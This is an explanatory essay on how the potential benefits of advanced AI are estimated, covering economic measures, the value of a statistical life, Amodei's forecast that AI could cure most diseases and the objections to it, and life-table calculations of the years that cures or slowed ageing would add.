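# The Potential Benefits of Advanced AI: How They Are Estimated and How Uncertain They Are

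## What counts as a benefit and how it is measured

The potential benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the gains in health, income and knowledge that people could get from systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including research. Estimates of those gains lie very far apart. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, predicts that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 1.1 to 1.6 percent to US output over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

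The gap matters because advanced AI may also be dangerous. A government deciding whether and when to allow it, and how much to spend on making it safe, must weigh the danger against the benefits. A one percent rise in output would justify hardly any risk of mass death, and delaying it would do little harm. But if advanced AI would end most disease, each year of delay would mean deaths that it could have prevented.

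### A benefit is a difference

The benefit of a technology is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose AI finds a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, and ordinary research would have found the same cure 15 years later. The AI has made the cure available 15 years earlier, which prevents at most 1.5 million deaths from the disease. Crediting the AI with preventing every future death from the disease would assume that researchers would never have found the cure without it.

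The right counterfactual depends on the decision. Evaluating a permanent ban on advanced AI means comparing a world that has it with one that never gets it. If the decision is whether to delay it by five years, the comparison is with a world that gets it five years later, perhaps in a safer form, and most of the long-run benefit cancels out because both worlds get it.

The world would also change without AI, and the more ordinary medicine achieves, the less is left for AI to add. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median person is a little over 30. He also works through cases in which death rates fall before anyone deploys advanced AI.

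### Output, productivity and consumer surplus

Economic forecasts about AI usually measure benefits in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Nguyen notes in *What is generative AI worth?*, a tracking page of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, that GDP leaves out unpaid care for children and the elderly and often misses improvements in health and safety. Accidents and pollution can even raise GDP, because people spend money on repairs and clean-up. Similarly, a cheap pill that replaced years of costly treatment could lower GDP at first while leaving patients far better off.

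The measure works even less well for AI, because AI's price can fall while its usefulness grows. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that a digital good in plentiful supply can cost next to nothing and still do people enormous good. Correcting for quality is a partial remedy. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate total US production of AI and adjust it using the prices that developers pay for access to models. If the price of a given quality of AI halves and sales stay flat in dollars, users are getting twice as much of it. This adjustment corrects the measure of how much AI the economy produces, but it doesn't measure how much people benefit from that AI.

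Economists' standard measure of technological progress is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country produces 1 percent more with the same workers, hours and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 1 percent. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Its estimate for GDP is well above that, because GDP also includes the output that comes from added investment. Total factor productivity misses whatever GDP misses. Statisticians also calculate its growth as the output growth left after accounting for labour and capital, so errors in measuring either one affect the result.

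Consumer surplus comes closer to measuring what users gain. It is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. A free tool worth $20 a month to its user yields $20 of surplus each month but may add almost nothing to GDP. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured this surplus in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, the paper behind the Stanford page. They asked American chatbot users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The economists used the share of people who refused each amount to draw a demand curve, then calculated the average value from the area under it.

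In March 2026 that average was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen reports that a later survey put the total at $183 billion in July 2026, and that the growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly. Vendors earned only about $14 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025, so users seem to keep most of the value.

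The valuations behind this average vary widely. The median user in March would have given up the tools for about $11. About 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted each of them at exactly $500, which accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 average. Nearly half the average therefore depends on the $500 cap, and they say a higher cap would raise the estimate. The answers are also hypothetical, since nobody had to give up the tools. Respondents considered losing their own access for a month while everyone else kept theirs, so the estimate cannot include effects on other people, such as faster science or lost skills.

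### Years of life and the price of a risk

For health, the simplest unit is life expectancy, the average number of years people have left if death rates stay as they are. It doesn't measure how healthy they are during those years. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, weights each year by the person's health, from 1 for full health down to 0 for a state no better than death. A treatment that raises someone's health from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years adds three QALYs, even if the person lives no longer. The weights come from people's differing judgements about how bad illnesses are, and QALYs don't count things people want beyond their own health, such as good lives for their children.

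To compare health benefits with money, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will together pay to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they pay $10 million in total and prevent one expected death. The figure values these small reductions in risk, not the life of a particular person. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Much of the economic writing on AI risk uses a round $10 million.

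The economist Charles Jones applies that figure to a catastrophe. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth

$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 per person.

The $100,000 is more than US output per head, which is about $85,000 a year. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) points out that income is a yearly amount, while the $100,000 protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. This makes the sum look less strange. Spread over the 10 or 20 years in which the risk might materialise, it comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones builds a model of safety spending on this reasoning.

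One weakness of this multiplication is that official values rest largely on the extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, and a 1 percent chance of death is far larger than the risk in most of those jobs. When the risk is that large, people's wealth starts to limit what they can pay to avoid it, while the compensation they would demand for accepting it keeps rising. Public spending can also imply a much lower value of life. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, reports that the economist Judy Chevalier inferred a value nearer $750,000 from what society spends on asteroid defence. That would cut the $100,000 to $7,500, about a month of output per head. Asteroid budgets are a poor guide to what people think their lives are worth, since a government may spend little on a danger because it has given it little attention. But they do suggest that governments don't act on the $10 million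 figure when a risk is rare and shared by everybody.

All of these units are totals or averages, so a gain that goes to a few people can look the same as one that reaches everyone. Ruan proposes counting only lasting, fairly distributed additions to people's capacity to live well, again measured against a counterfactual. Ruan thus identifies what the standard units omit, but the proposal is deliberately conceptual and provides no figure to compare with theirs.

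### Chance, time and risk aversion

Advanced AI might bring its benefits, fail to bring them, or end in disaster, and any estimate has to combine those possibilities. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10 percent chance of a $1 trillion gain has an expected value of $100 billion. Suppose p is the probability of an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills all or nearly all people, and V is the upside, meaning the total benefit if people build advanced AI and no catastrophe follows. The upside then adds (1 − p) × V to the expected value. If p is 10 percent, the upside adds nine-tenths of V, but the sum also has to include a 10 percent chance of losing everything people would otherwise have had.

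The hazard rate, m, is the chance that a person alive at the start of a year dies during it. If m never changed with age, average remaining life would be 1/m, so a hazard of 1 percent a year would give 100 years. In rich countries, healthy people aged 20 to 25 face a hazard of about 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year. Bostrom assumes it stays at 0.07 percent for life and gets 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The division is correct, but it is not evidence about whether medicine could ever keep a person's hazard that low for centuries.

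A discount rate gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. At 3 percent a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for about 23 percent of the same benefit today. An endless series of good years has a present value of about 33 good years at that rate, and about 100 at 1 percent. Someone who discounts at 3 percent will therefore value a 1,400-year life much less than someone who does not discount, even if both accept the same medical forecast.

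Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth 1/c^γ to a person who consumes c. Jones uses a value of 2, under another symbol. At that value, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter, and unlimited wealth is worth only twice as much as a single doubling. A person with such preferences would accept little risk to a comfortable life for faster growth alone.

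Bostrom applies the same curve to years of life. He observes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. He sets γ for life-years at 0.26, a typical value in health economics, which makes a life 35 times as long worth about 14 times as much. The γ for consumption and the γ for life-years measure different preferences, so a reader who substitutes one for the other will badly misjudge the result.

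### Whose benefits count

The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of all possible future people, including those whose existence depends on our choices. The same policy can therefore rank high on one view and low on the other. A cure that arrives in 60 years would come too late for most people alive today, so delay matters a great deal on the person-affecting view. If all possible future generations count, delay matters very little compared with any change in the chance that those generations will exist. Bostrom (2003) calculated that, for a utilitarian who adds up all welfare, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

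In his 2026 paper, he adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. Jones's baseline likewise gives future generations no weight. An estimate of V is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states whose welfare it includes.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Estimates of the benefits draw on five kinds of evidence.

- Arguments from mechanism trace the steps by which AI could produce a gain, and can establish that it is possible and which steps would hold it back.
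- Demographic and economic calculations establish what follows from stated assumptions, for instance how many years people would gain if nobody died of cancer.
- Experiments that give AI to some people at random and withhold it from others establish cause and effect, for the tasks and the weeks they cover.
- Observed results, such as drug trials and national statistics, establish what has happened outside the laboratory, though often not why: US output may have grown because of spending on AI infrastructure and not because AI made workers more productive, as The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* cautions.
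- Surveys establish what experts or the public believe, which is informative about the future only as far as such beliefs have proved right before.

Experiments and observed results exist only for systems that people already use, while claims about systems not yet built rest on mechanisms, calculations and opinions. Company statements often mix the two kinds of claim. According to Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026), Anthropic's founders told investors that their work can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes", and also that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease. A drug company can check the first claim now by timing the reports for a few finished trials. The second depends largely on what later systems can do. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei, one of the founders, conceded that the promise to cure cancer is by now "more a cliche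 than it is inspiring" and that most people find it deceptive.

The boundary moves as models improve. According to Mion, Claude, an existing Anthropic model, has already discovered a molecular machine that may represent a new gene-editing mechanism, though the discovery has not yet been used to treat a patient. Still, an estimate of the benefits on one side of the boundary does not apply to the other. The value of chatbots to Americans could stop growing at $183 billion and a later research system might still cure diseases, or every adult could come to use a chatbot without any drug reaching patients sooner. Acemoglu's low estimate starts from cost savings that researchers have measured on tasks with existing tools, while Amodei's prediction depends on AI that does the research itself, so both could be right about the systems they describe.

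## The argument that AI will cure most diseases

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. He reasons from how biological research works. He calls his forecasts guesses and says that his list of diseases is not based on a rigorous method.

### What Amodei means by powerful AI

The five to ten years start only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and programming. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing experiments, and it can work on a task alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

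Amodei argues that powerful AI would be more like a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, tells technicians or robots how to run them, and invents new ways of measuring. He is responding to the many biologists who think of AI as a tool for analysing data, which can be no better than the data people feed it. Because he is describing a different kind of system, the successes and limits of today's data tools are only weak evidence about his claim.

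### From a few discoveries to a century of progress

Amodei says that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer.

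He then guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often:

10 discoveries a year × 5 to 10 years = 50 to 100 discoveries.

Human biologists would need 50 to 100 years to make as many at the present rate. Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

His argument depends on the factor of ten, and he gives several reasons for it. The same few researchers often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have come earlier. He notes that scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be a general tool for editing genes. Successful projects often started small, with little money. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. He adds that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's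 system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outdid decades of human work on one narrow problem.

These are good reasons to think that better researchers would find things sooner, but they don't show why the factor should be ten rather than three or thirty. Some of the evidence also has other explanations. The same laboratories may keep succeeding because they attract the most money and the best students. A list of breakthroughs that started small leaves out the small projects that failed. In the case of CRISPR, biologists noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in the 1980s, but no experiment showed that the sequences belong to an immune system until 2007. A cleverer scientist might have proposed that experiment years earlier, but somebody would still have had to run it.

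Amodei estimates that the rest of biomedical progress, up to half of the total, doesn't come directly from major discoveries, though he thinks it mostly follows from them. Suppose instead that this half continues at today's pace while major discoveries come ten times as fast. If the two halves add up, progress runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the present rate, and ten years bring 55 years' worth. But if every advance needs both kinds of work, one after the other, and each currently takes half the time, the time per advance falls only to 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of what it was, and ten years bring about 18 years' worth. The slow half is then a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

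### The limits he concedes

Amodei argues that several limits would keep even superhuman intelligence from solving every problem within days. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments also slow progress, and no intelligence can break the laws of physics.

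He expects AI to get around most of these limits over time, for example by developing experiments on cells to replace experiments on live animals. Because some delay is unavoidable, he strongly doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, so the limits would slow progress mainly in the first year or two.

Some readers think he concedes too much. Nobody has ever applied so much intellectual labour to a single problem, they argue, so nobody can be sure that a particular bottleneck has no way round it. That is fair, but the lack of precedent also makes it uncertain whether AI will find one within ten years.

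### What he expects for each disease

The essay's forecasts differ from disease to disease. Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. He thinks most mental illness can probably be cured. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 percent or more, though some rare and difficult cancers would remain. He expects medicine to prevent Alzheimer's disease, but says that damage already done may be very hard to reverse. He lists heart disease under "improved treatment of most other ailments". He also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150 years.

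His cancer forecast can be checked against the trend he cites for it. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, which he says puts human science on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, compressing 50 to 100 years of progress would cut the death rate by 64 to 87 percent, and a 95 percent reduction would take about 148 years of progress. Any reduction beyond the trend would have to come from discoveries better than those of the past. Part of the past decline also came from people smoking less, which faster research would not repeat.

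### How the claim has changed

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a similar forecast in 2025. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease* that Hassabis has spoken of a possible "end of disease" within a decade and argued that AI could cut drug discovery from ten years to a few weeks. Hassabis cites AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists find a molecule that binds to it, but they can't tell from the shape whether interfering with the protein will make a patient better.

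Amodei's own statements have varied. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. If it arrives within one to two years and the cures take another five to ten, they would come between 2032 and 2038. In August he was more subdued, writing that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). He thought only "actually curing cancer" would win people over.

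Three months later, Anthropic was selling its shares to the public. In a video for investors, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and he thought this would take less than a decade (Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer*). Around the same time, he was still talking about a century of medical progress in ten years (Open Magazine, *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10*).

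The claim in the video goes further than Amodei's essay. Its ten years start now rather than when powerful AI arrives. It also includes an end to heart disease, for which he had expected only better treatment, and omits his expectation that some cancers would remain. Amodei had already given a similar date in 2024, when he wrote that his list might come true 7 to 12 years later, by 2036 at the latest, on what he called an aggressive timeline for AI. Investors heard that fast scenario as the expected one, although he added that an "age of miracles" depended on doing things right.

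The founders' letter to the same investors is more careful. In a passage quoted on Anthropic's page for its share offering, the founders write that AI, "if managed well", "could" bring cures for major diseases "within reach". Another passage mentions "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease. Neither passage gives a date. The prospectus is just as cautious about the gene-editing find that Anthropic announced in September, describing it as a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*). By Amodei's reasoning, new gene-editing tools are the kind of discovery that matters most. The number that AI produces over the next few years, and how many of them prove useful, will therefore be an early test of his factor of ten.

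### Three meanings of "cure"

A claim that AI will cure a disease can mean that a working treatment exists, that regulators have approved it, or that most patients have received it. Years can separate these events. Pills that cure hepatitis C in nearly everyone who takes them were on the market by 2014, but a decade later most infected people worldwide had not received them.

Cures could be "within reach", in the founders' phrase, as soon as treatments exist, but cancer would become a relic of the past only after most patients had been treated, including those in poor countries. Amodei argues that medicine has a better record of adoption than other technologies, because people generally use drugs once companies have developed them. Even so, he estimates that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, which would leave many people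 there still waiting at the end of that period.

An example from Burkina Faso shows why delivery is slow. A team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The dashboards showed that clinics had seen over 6,000 pregnant women for check-ups but had recorded only 1,762 births attended by a health worker. AI helped the team find this gap quickly. Doctors have long known how to make childbirth safer, but closing the gap may take more midwives or better roads.

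### The objections, and the reply about large effects

Doctors and drug executives rejected the roadshow claim within days. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Redacción Médica's *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026) reports that scientists find the new prophecy unconvincing and that such prophecies about AI in medicine keep recurring. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the projections "complete BS". His reason, Shrivastav reports, was that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms, whose task was to analyse 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a viable drug on its own. That is a serious objection to AI companies' claims about their existing tools, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could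 run a whole research programme, which none of those firms had.

The more general objections concern what happens after somebody has designed a promising molecule. Amodei's main reply is that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. They would quickly see the benefit of a drug that works very well.

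The statistics of trials support him on size. Under the usual standards, a trial comparing a drug with a placebo needs roughly

16 / d² participants in each group,

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal spread (the standard deviation) of outcomes among patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 people per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Making the drug four times as effective cuts the number of participants to a sixteenth.

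Testing a drug's safety can take many people, however well the drug works. If n people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 12 percent when 25 people have taken it. Ruling out a harm that affects one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people. Dying patients may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but healthy people offered a pill to prevent Alzheimer's would have less reason to.

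Another objection is that "cancer" and "mental illness" each cover many diseases. Tumours differ in their mutations and can evolve resistance, so a drug that cures one cancer often does nothing for another. Psychiatrists diagnose mostly by symptoms, and two people with depression may have little in common biologically. Amodei agrees that cancer is extremely varied and expects AI to design treatments for the genome of each patient's tumour, which now takes too much money and expert time. Large effects would make these treatments easier to test, since they can be detected in the small trials that rare cancers allow. But each of the many treatments would still need some testing.

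The objection that models of disease are poor is harder to answer. Researchers test drugs on cells and animals before they test them on people, and the results are often misleading. Mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's, for instance, so scientists give them human genes that cause something like it, and many drugs that helped these mice later failed in patients. AI could design a molecule that acts perfectly on its target but fails to treat the disease because the target was wrong. The reply about large effects doesn't meet this objection, because it works only if researchers can already tell which drugs will have large effects in people. Amodei hopes that AI will develop better animal and cell models, or even simulations. But researchers would have to check a new model's predictions against results from people, which take years to collect for many diseases.

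The speed of the disease also sets a minimum length for many trials. Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months and which he thinks should have taken about two. The vaccines were very effective, but their trials still enrolled tens of thousands of people because only a few participants caught the disease in any one month. The trials finished quickly because the virus was widespread and the vaccines worked within weeks. Alzheimer's, however, develops over decades. If a drug works only when people start taking it ten years before their first symptoms, enrolling more people won't shorten the trial. A reliable early sign of the disease, in the blood for example, could, but researchers first have to show that changing the sign changes the disease. Amodei accepts a version of this point about ageing, acknowledging that people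 might double the human lifespan within the period without yet knowing that they had.

The two sides are closer on regulation. Amodei thinks that bureaucracy adds needless delay, and he points out that regulators already have a faster track for drugs that work very well. Governments could make it faster still, but that is a political decision that a more intelligent AI wouldn't settle.

### How much time faster discovery would save

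Developing a drug takes 10 to 12 years, and Shrivastav reports that laboratory work, animal tests, human trials and regulatory review account for much of that. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, of which 5 come before the first human trial. If AI eliminated those 5 years, 7 would remain, and the whole process would be only 1.7 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, all the stages together would have to take 1.2 years. Amodei uses a similar figure in his essay, about one year per drug from start to finish, and his forecast depends on it as much as on faster discovery.

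So far AI has shortened some early steps. *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (October 2026) describes how an Anthropic research model designed small proteins that attach to the toxins in scorpion venom, working from one prompt and four follow-ups. Outside laboratories then tested 211 of the designs for binding. According to Anthropic, this early step usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. Eliminating a three-month step would save about 2 percent of a 12-year process.

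Faster discovery does not by itself shorten the wait for each drug. Suppose AI makes discoveries ten times as fast from today, but each one still needs seven years of trials and review. Only discoveries from the first three years would lead to approved drugs within a decade, giving 3 × 10 = 30 years' worth of progress, not 100. None would lead to approved drugs within five years. If trials and review took one year, the decade would bring 9 × 10 = 90 years' worth.

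Failed attempts and the wait for powerful AI take up more of the decade. The table totals the years from now in some invented but plausible cases, assuming powerful AI arrives in two years.

| Case | Wait for AI | Work before trials | Failed attempts | Successful trial and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant discovery, first drug works | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Instant discovery, one drug fails after 4 years | 2 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
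| Trials take half as long, one drug fails after 2 years | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| One year per attempt, third attempt works | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the first case, a drug is approved one year before the ten years end, which leaves very little time to treat most of the world's patients. Only the last case leaves five years. The ten-year claim holds in its strongest sense only if trials, approval and delivery all take less time and few attempts fail one after another.

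Researchers can avoid some of the delay from failures by testing many drugs at once. If each drug independently had a 10 percent chance of working, testing 22 would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. The chances wouldn't be independent if all 22 drugs rested on the same mistaken theory of the disease, which is another reason poor disease models matter so much.

### Who gains from the claim

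Amodei has a lot of money at stake. Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion and now faces pressure from shareholders to make a profit, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* describes curing diseases as part of the company's plan to become profitable. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. Amodei wrote in his essay that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because AI companies that praise them "can come off like propagandists". He published his prediction two years before the share sale, so the sale can't be its source, though Anthropic was already raising money from investors then. The sale may help explain why the video left out the essay's conditions.

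Some of the sceptics have interests too. Vertex earns its money by developing drugs, and its experience of running long trials would be worth less if trials became short and easy. But it would also profit from cheaper discovery, so Leiden has interests on both sides. Other sceptics have ties to the people they doubt. For *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*, The Information interviewed Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies how to use AI in healthcare. Topol considers himself a Hassabis "superfan", and Hassabis wrote an endorsement for his book.

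## What curing diseases would add to life, and what it is worth

If AI led to a cure for cancer, the people saved would later die of something else. The number of years a cure adds therefore depends on all the other causes of death, and demographers calculate it using life tables.

### Removing one cause of death

A life table follows 100,000 imaginary newborns, applying one year's actual death rates to them at each age until nobody is left. Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years they live. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts it at 79.0 years. Of the 100,000 newborns, about 84,100 reach the age of 65, 43,800 reach 85 and 2,100 reach 100.

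Demographers estimate the effect of a cure by constructing a cause-deleted life table. They subtract the deaths from one disease at every age, keep the death rates from all other causes, and recalculate life expectancy. *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019* applies this method to a population with a life expectancy of 79.39 years. Eliminating deaths from cardiovascular disease would add 8.13 years, cancer 2.68, respiratory disease 0.88 and diabetes 0.24. *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020*, which counts strokes separately from heart disease, estimates that in Liangshan, a poor prefecture in south-western China, eliminating heart disease would add 2.77 years and eliminating cancer about 1.8.

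The gain from curing cancer is small partly because most people die of other things, and the cure would not lengthen their lives at all. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* puts an American's lifetime chance of dying of cancer at 22 percent, and of heart disease at 31 percent. Cancer also kills mostly older people, whom another disease would often have killed before long. Demographers call these other dangers competing risks. Philipson, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*, project 30.7 million US cancer deaths between 2030 and 2064, with a loss of 380 million years of life. That is about 12.4 years per death. Combining the two figures gives a rough gain for the average American:

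0.22 × 12.4 years = 2.7 years.

A cause-deleted table assumes that people saved from one disease face the same risk from the others as everybody else. This is often too optimistic, because a smoker cured of lung cancer still has a higher than average risk of heart disease.

### Why halving death rates adds about eight years

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. They double about every eight years. In the table by Arias and colleagues, people in their early nineties die at 77 times the rate of people in their early forties, or 6.3 doublings in 50 years. The rise is slower than average in middle age and faster in old age.

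If medicine halved the death rate at every age, a 70-year-old would have the death rate that a 62-year-old has today, and most people would die about eight years later. Life expectancy would rise slightly less, by about 7.8 years based on the 2024 table, because some people would still die young, before the delay could help them much.

The same reasoning gives a rule for other reductions. If medicine removes a fraction s of the death rate at every age, it adds roughly

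8 × log₂(1 / (1 − s)) years.

| Deaths removed at every age | s | Years added |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 22% | 2.9 |
| Heart disease | 31% | 4.3 |
| Cancer and heart disease | 53% | 8.7 |
| Nine deaths in ten | 90% | 27 |
| All but one death in 500 | 99.8% | 72 |

The first three rows use the lifetime chances from around 2000. They are approximate because neither disease causes the same share of deaths at every age. Deaths from heart disease have fallen since around 2000, and by 2023 the two diseases together caused about 42 percent of US deaths, which would reduce the gain from curing both to about six years. In China, curing both cancer and all cardiovascular disease would add more than the sum of the separate gains, which is 10.8 years.

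By this rule, cures alone are very unlikely to produce the 150-year lifespan that Amodei suggests. Adding 71 years would require halving the death rate at every age about nine times, to roughly one five-hundredth of today's rate.

### Slowing or stopping ageing

Curing diseases lowers the death rate but leaves it doubling every eight years. If medicine slowed ageing itself, the doubling would take longer. At half speed, people would spend two years at each biological age instead of one, and face its death rate for twice as long. The average 20-year-old would then have

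2 × 52 = 104 years left,

where 52 is the number of years they would have left if all of today's death rates doubled. A 20-year-old now has 59.7 years left. Halving the speed of ageing would therefore add about 44 years, against about eight for halving the death rates.

If doctors could keep returning people to the condition of a 20-year-old, the death rate would stop rising with age. Bostrom assumes this when he calculates an average life of 1,400 years. His formula for the average is 1/m, where m is the constant yearly hazard. The chance of surviving t years is e^(−mt), and adding up these chances over all future years gives 1/m. His hazard matches the latest US figures, in which Arias and colleagues put the chance of dying between the ages of 20 and 21 at 0.000714. Individual lifespans would vary widely, with half of all people dying within about 970 years and one in ten living for more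 than 3,200.

The average also depends heavily on the choice of m. The hazard for 20-year-old men alone gives about 970 years, while the hazard for ten-year-olds gives about 10,200. Bostrom notes that most deaths among people in their early twenties have external causes, such as accidents. He considers 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths too. But the calculation assumes that no new danger appears for centuries. An additional 0.1 percent chance each year of dying in a war or pandemic would reduce the average to about 580 years.

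Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain of 20 years, for the case in which ageing itself remains untreated. Under the rule above, even that would require medicine to cut death rates at every age by more than 80 percent.

For the death rate to stay constant, the body would have to repair damage as fast as it accumulates. That damage includes cancer-causing mutations and lost brain cells, which doctors would have to replace without erasing memories. Much slower ageing than ours seems biologically possible, because bowhead whales can live for 200 years and the death rate of hydras, tiny freshwater animals, appears not to rise with age. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice by roughly 10 to 25 percent, and biologists have restored some of the vision that mice had lost by returning cells in their eyes to a more youthful state.

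The evidence in people is much weaker. No trial has yet shown that a treatment slows human ageing. One often-cited study of reversing ageing followed nine men for a year and measured chemical marks in their blood cells, which can't establish that they will live longer. The longest documented life is still that of a person who died in 1997 at 122. Medical progress over the past century has mostly delayed the age at which death rates climb, and has done little to make them climb more slowly.

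Opinions differ on how far life could be extended. The Tony Blair Institute wants rich countries to aim for 30 more years of healthy life by 2050. David Sinclair, a Harvard biologist who has founded companies to develop treatments for ageing, answered "I don't know" when asked whether there is a limit to how long people could live, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Is aging a disease?* (2021). The animal evidence makes large gains conceivable, but it gives no reason to favour an estimate of 1,400 years over one of 140.

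### Turning years into money

Most economists who value these gains use a method that Murphy and Topel (2006) set out in *The Value of Health and Longevity*. They first calculate the value of one year of life, which they take to be more than a year's pay. Free time has value as well, and people get more enjoyment from what they consume than they pay for it. A 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 for 2,000 hours of work has about as many hours of free time, so his "full income" is $120,000. They estimate that each dollar of it brings a further $2.11 in surplus, so the year is worth

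$120,000 + 2.11 × $120,000 = $373,000.

For each future year, the calculation multiplies the value of a life-year by how much a cure would raise a person's chance of being alive then. It discounts the results, adds them up, and repeats this for everyone in the US and for future births. The value of a life-year peaks at around age 50 and falls by more than half by 80, because the calculation assumes that people in worse health consume less.

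On this basis, a permanent 1 percent reduction in cancer deaths is worth nearly $500 billion in 2004 dollars, and a cure is worth about $50 trillion, or about four years of US output at the time. A 10 percent reduction in deaths from all causes is worth $18.5 trillion. To check such large sums, Murphy and Topel imagine a 30-year-old man choosing between keeping his present health and taking $1 million with the life expectancy of 1900, which was 11.3 years shorter. Their estimates imply that he would value the two options about equally.

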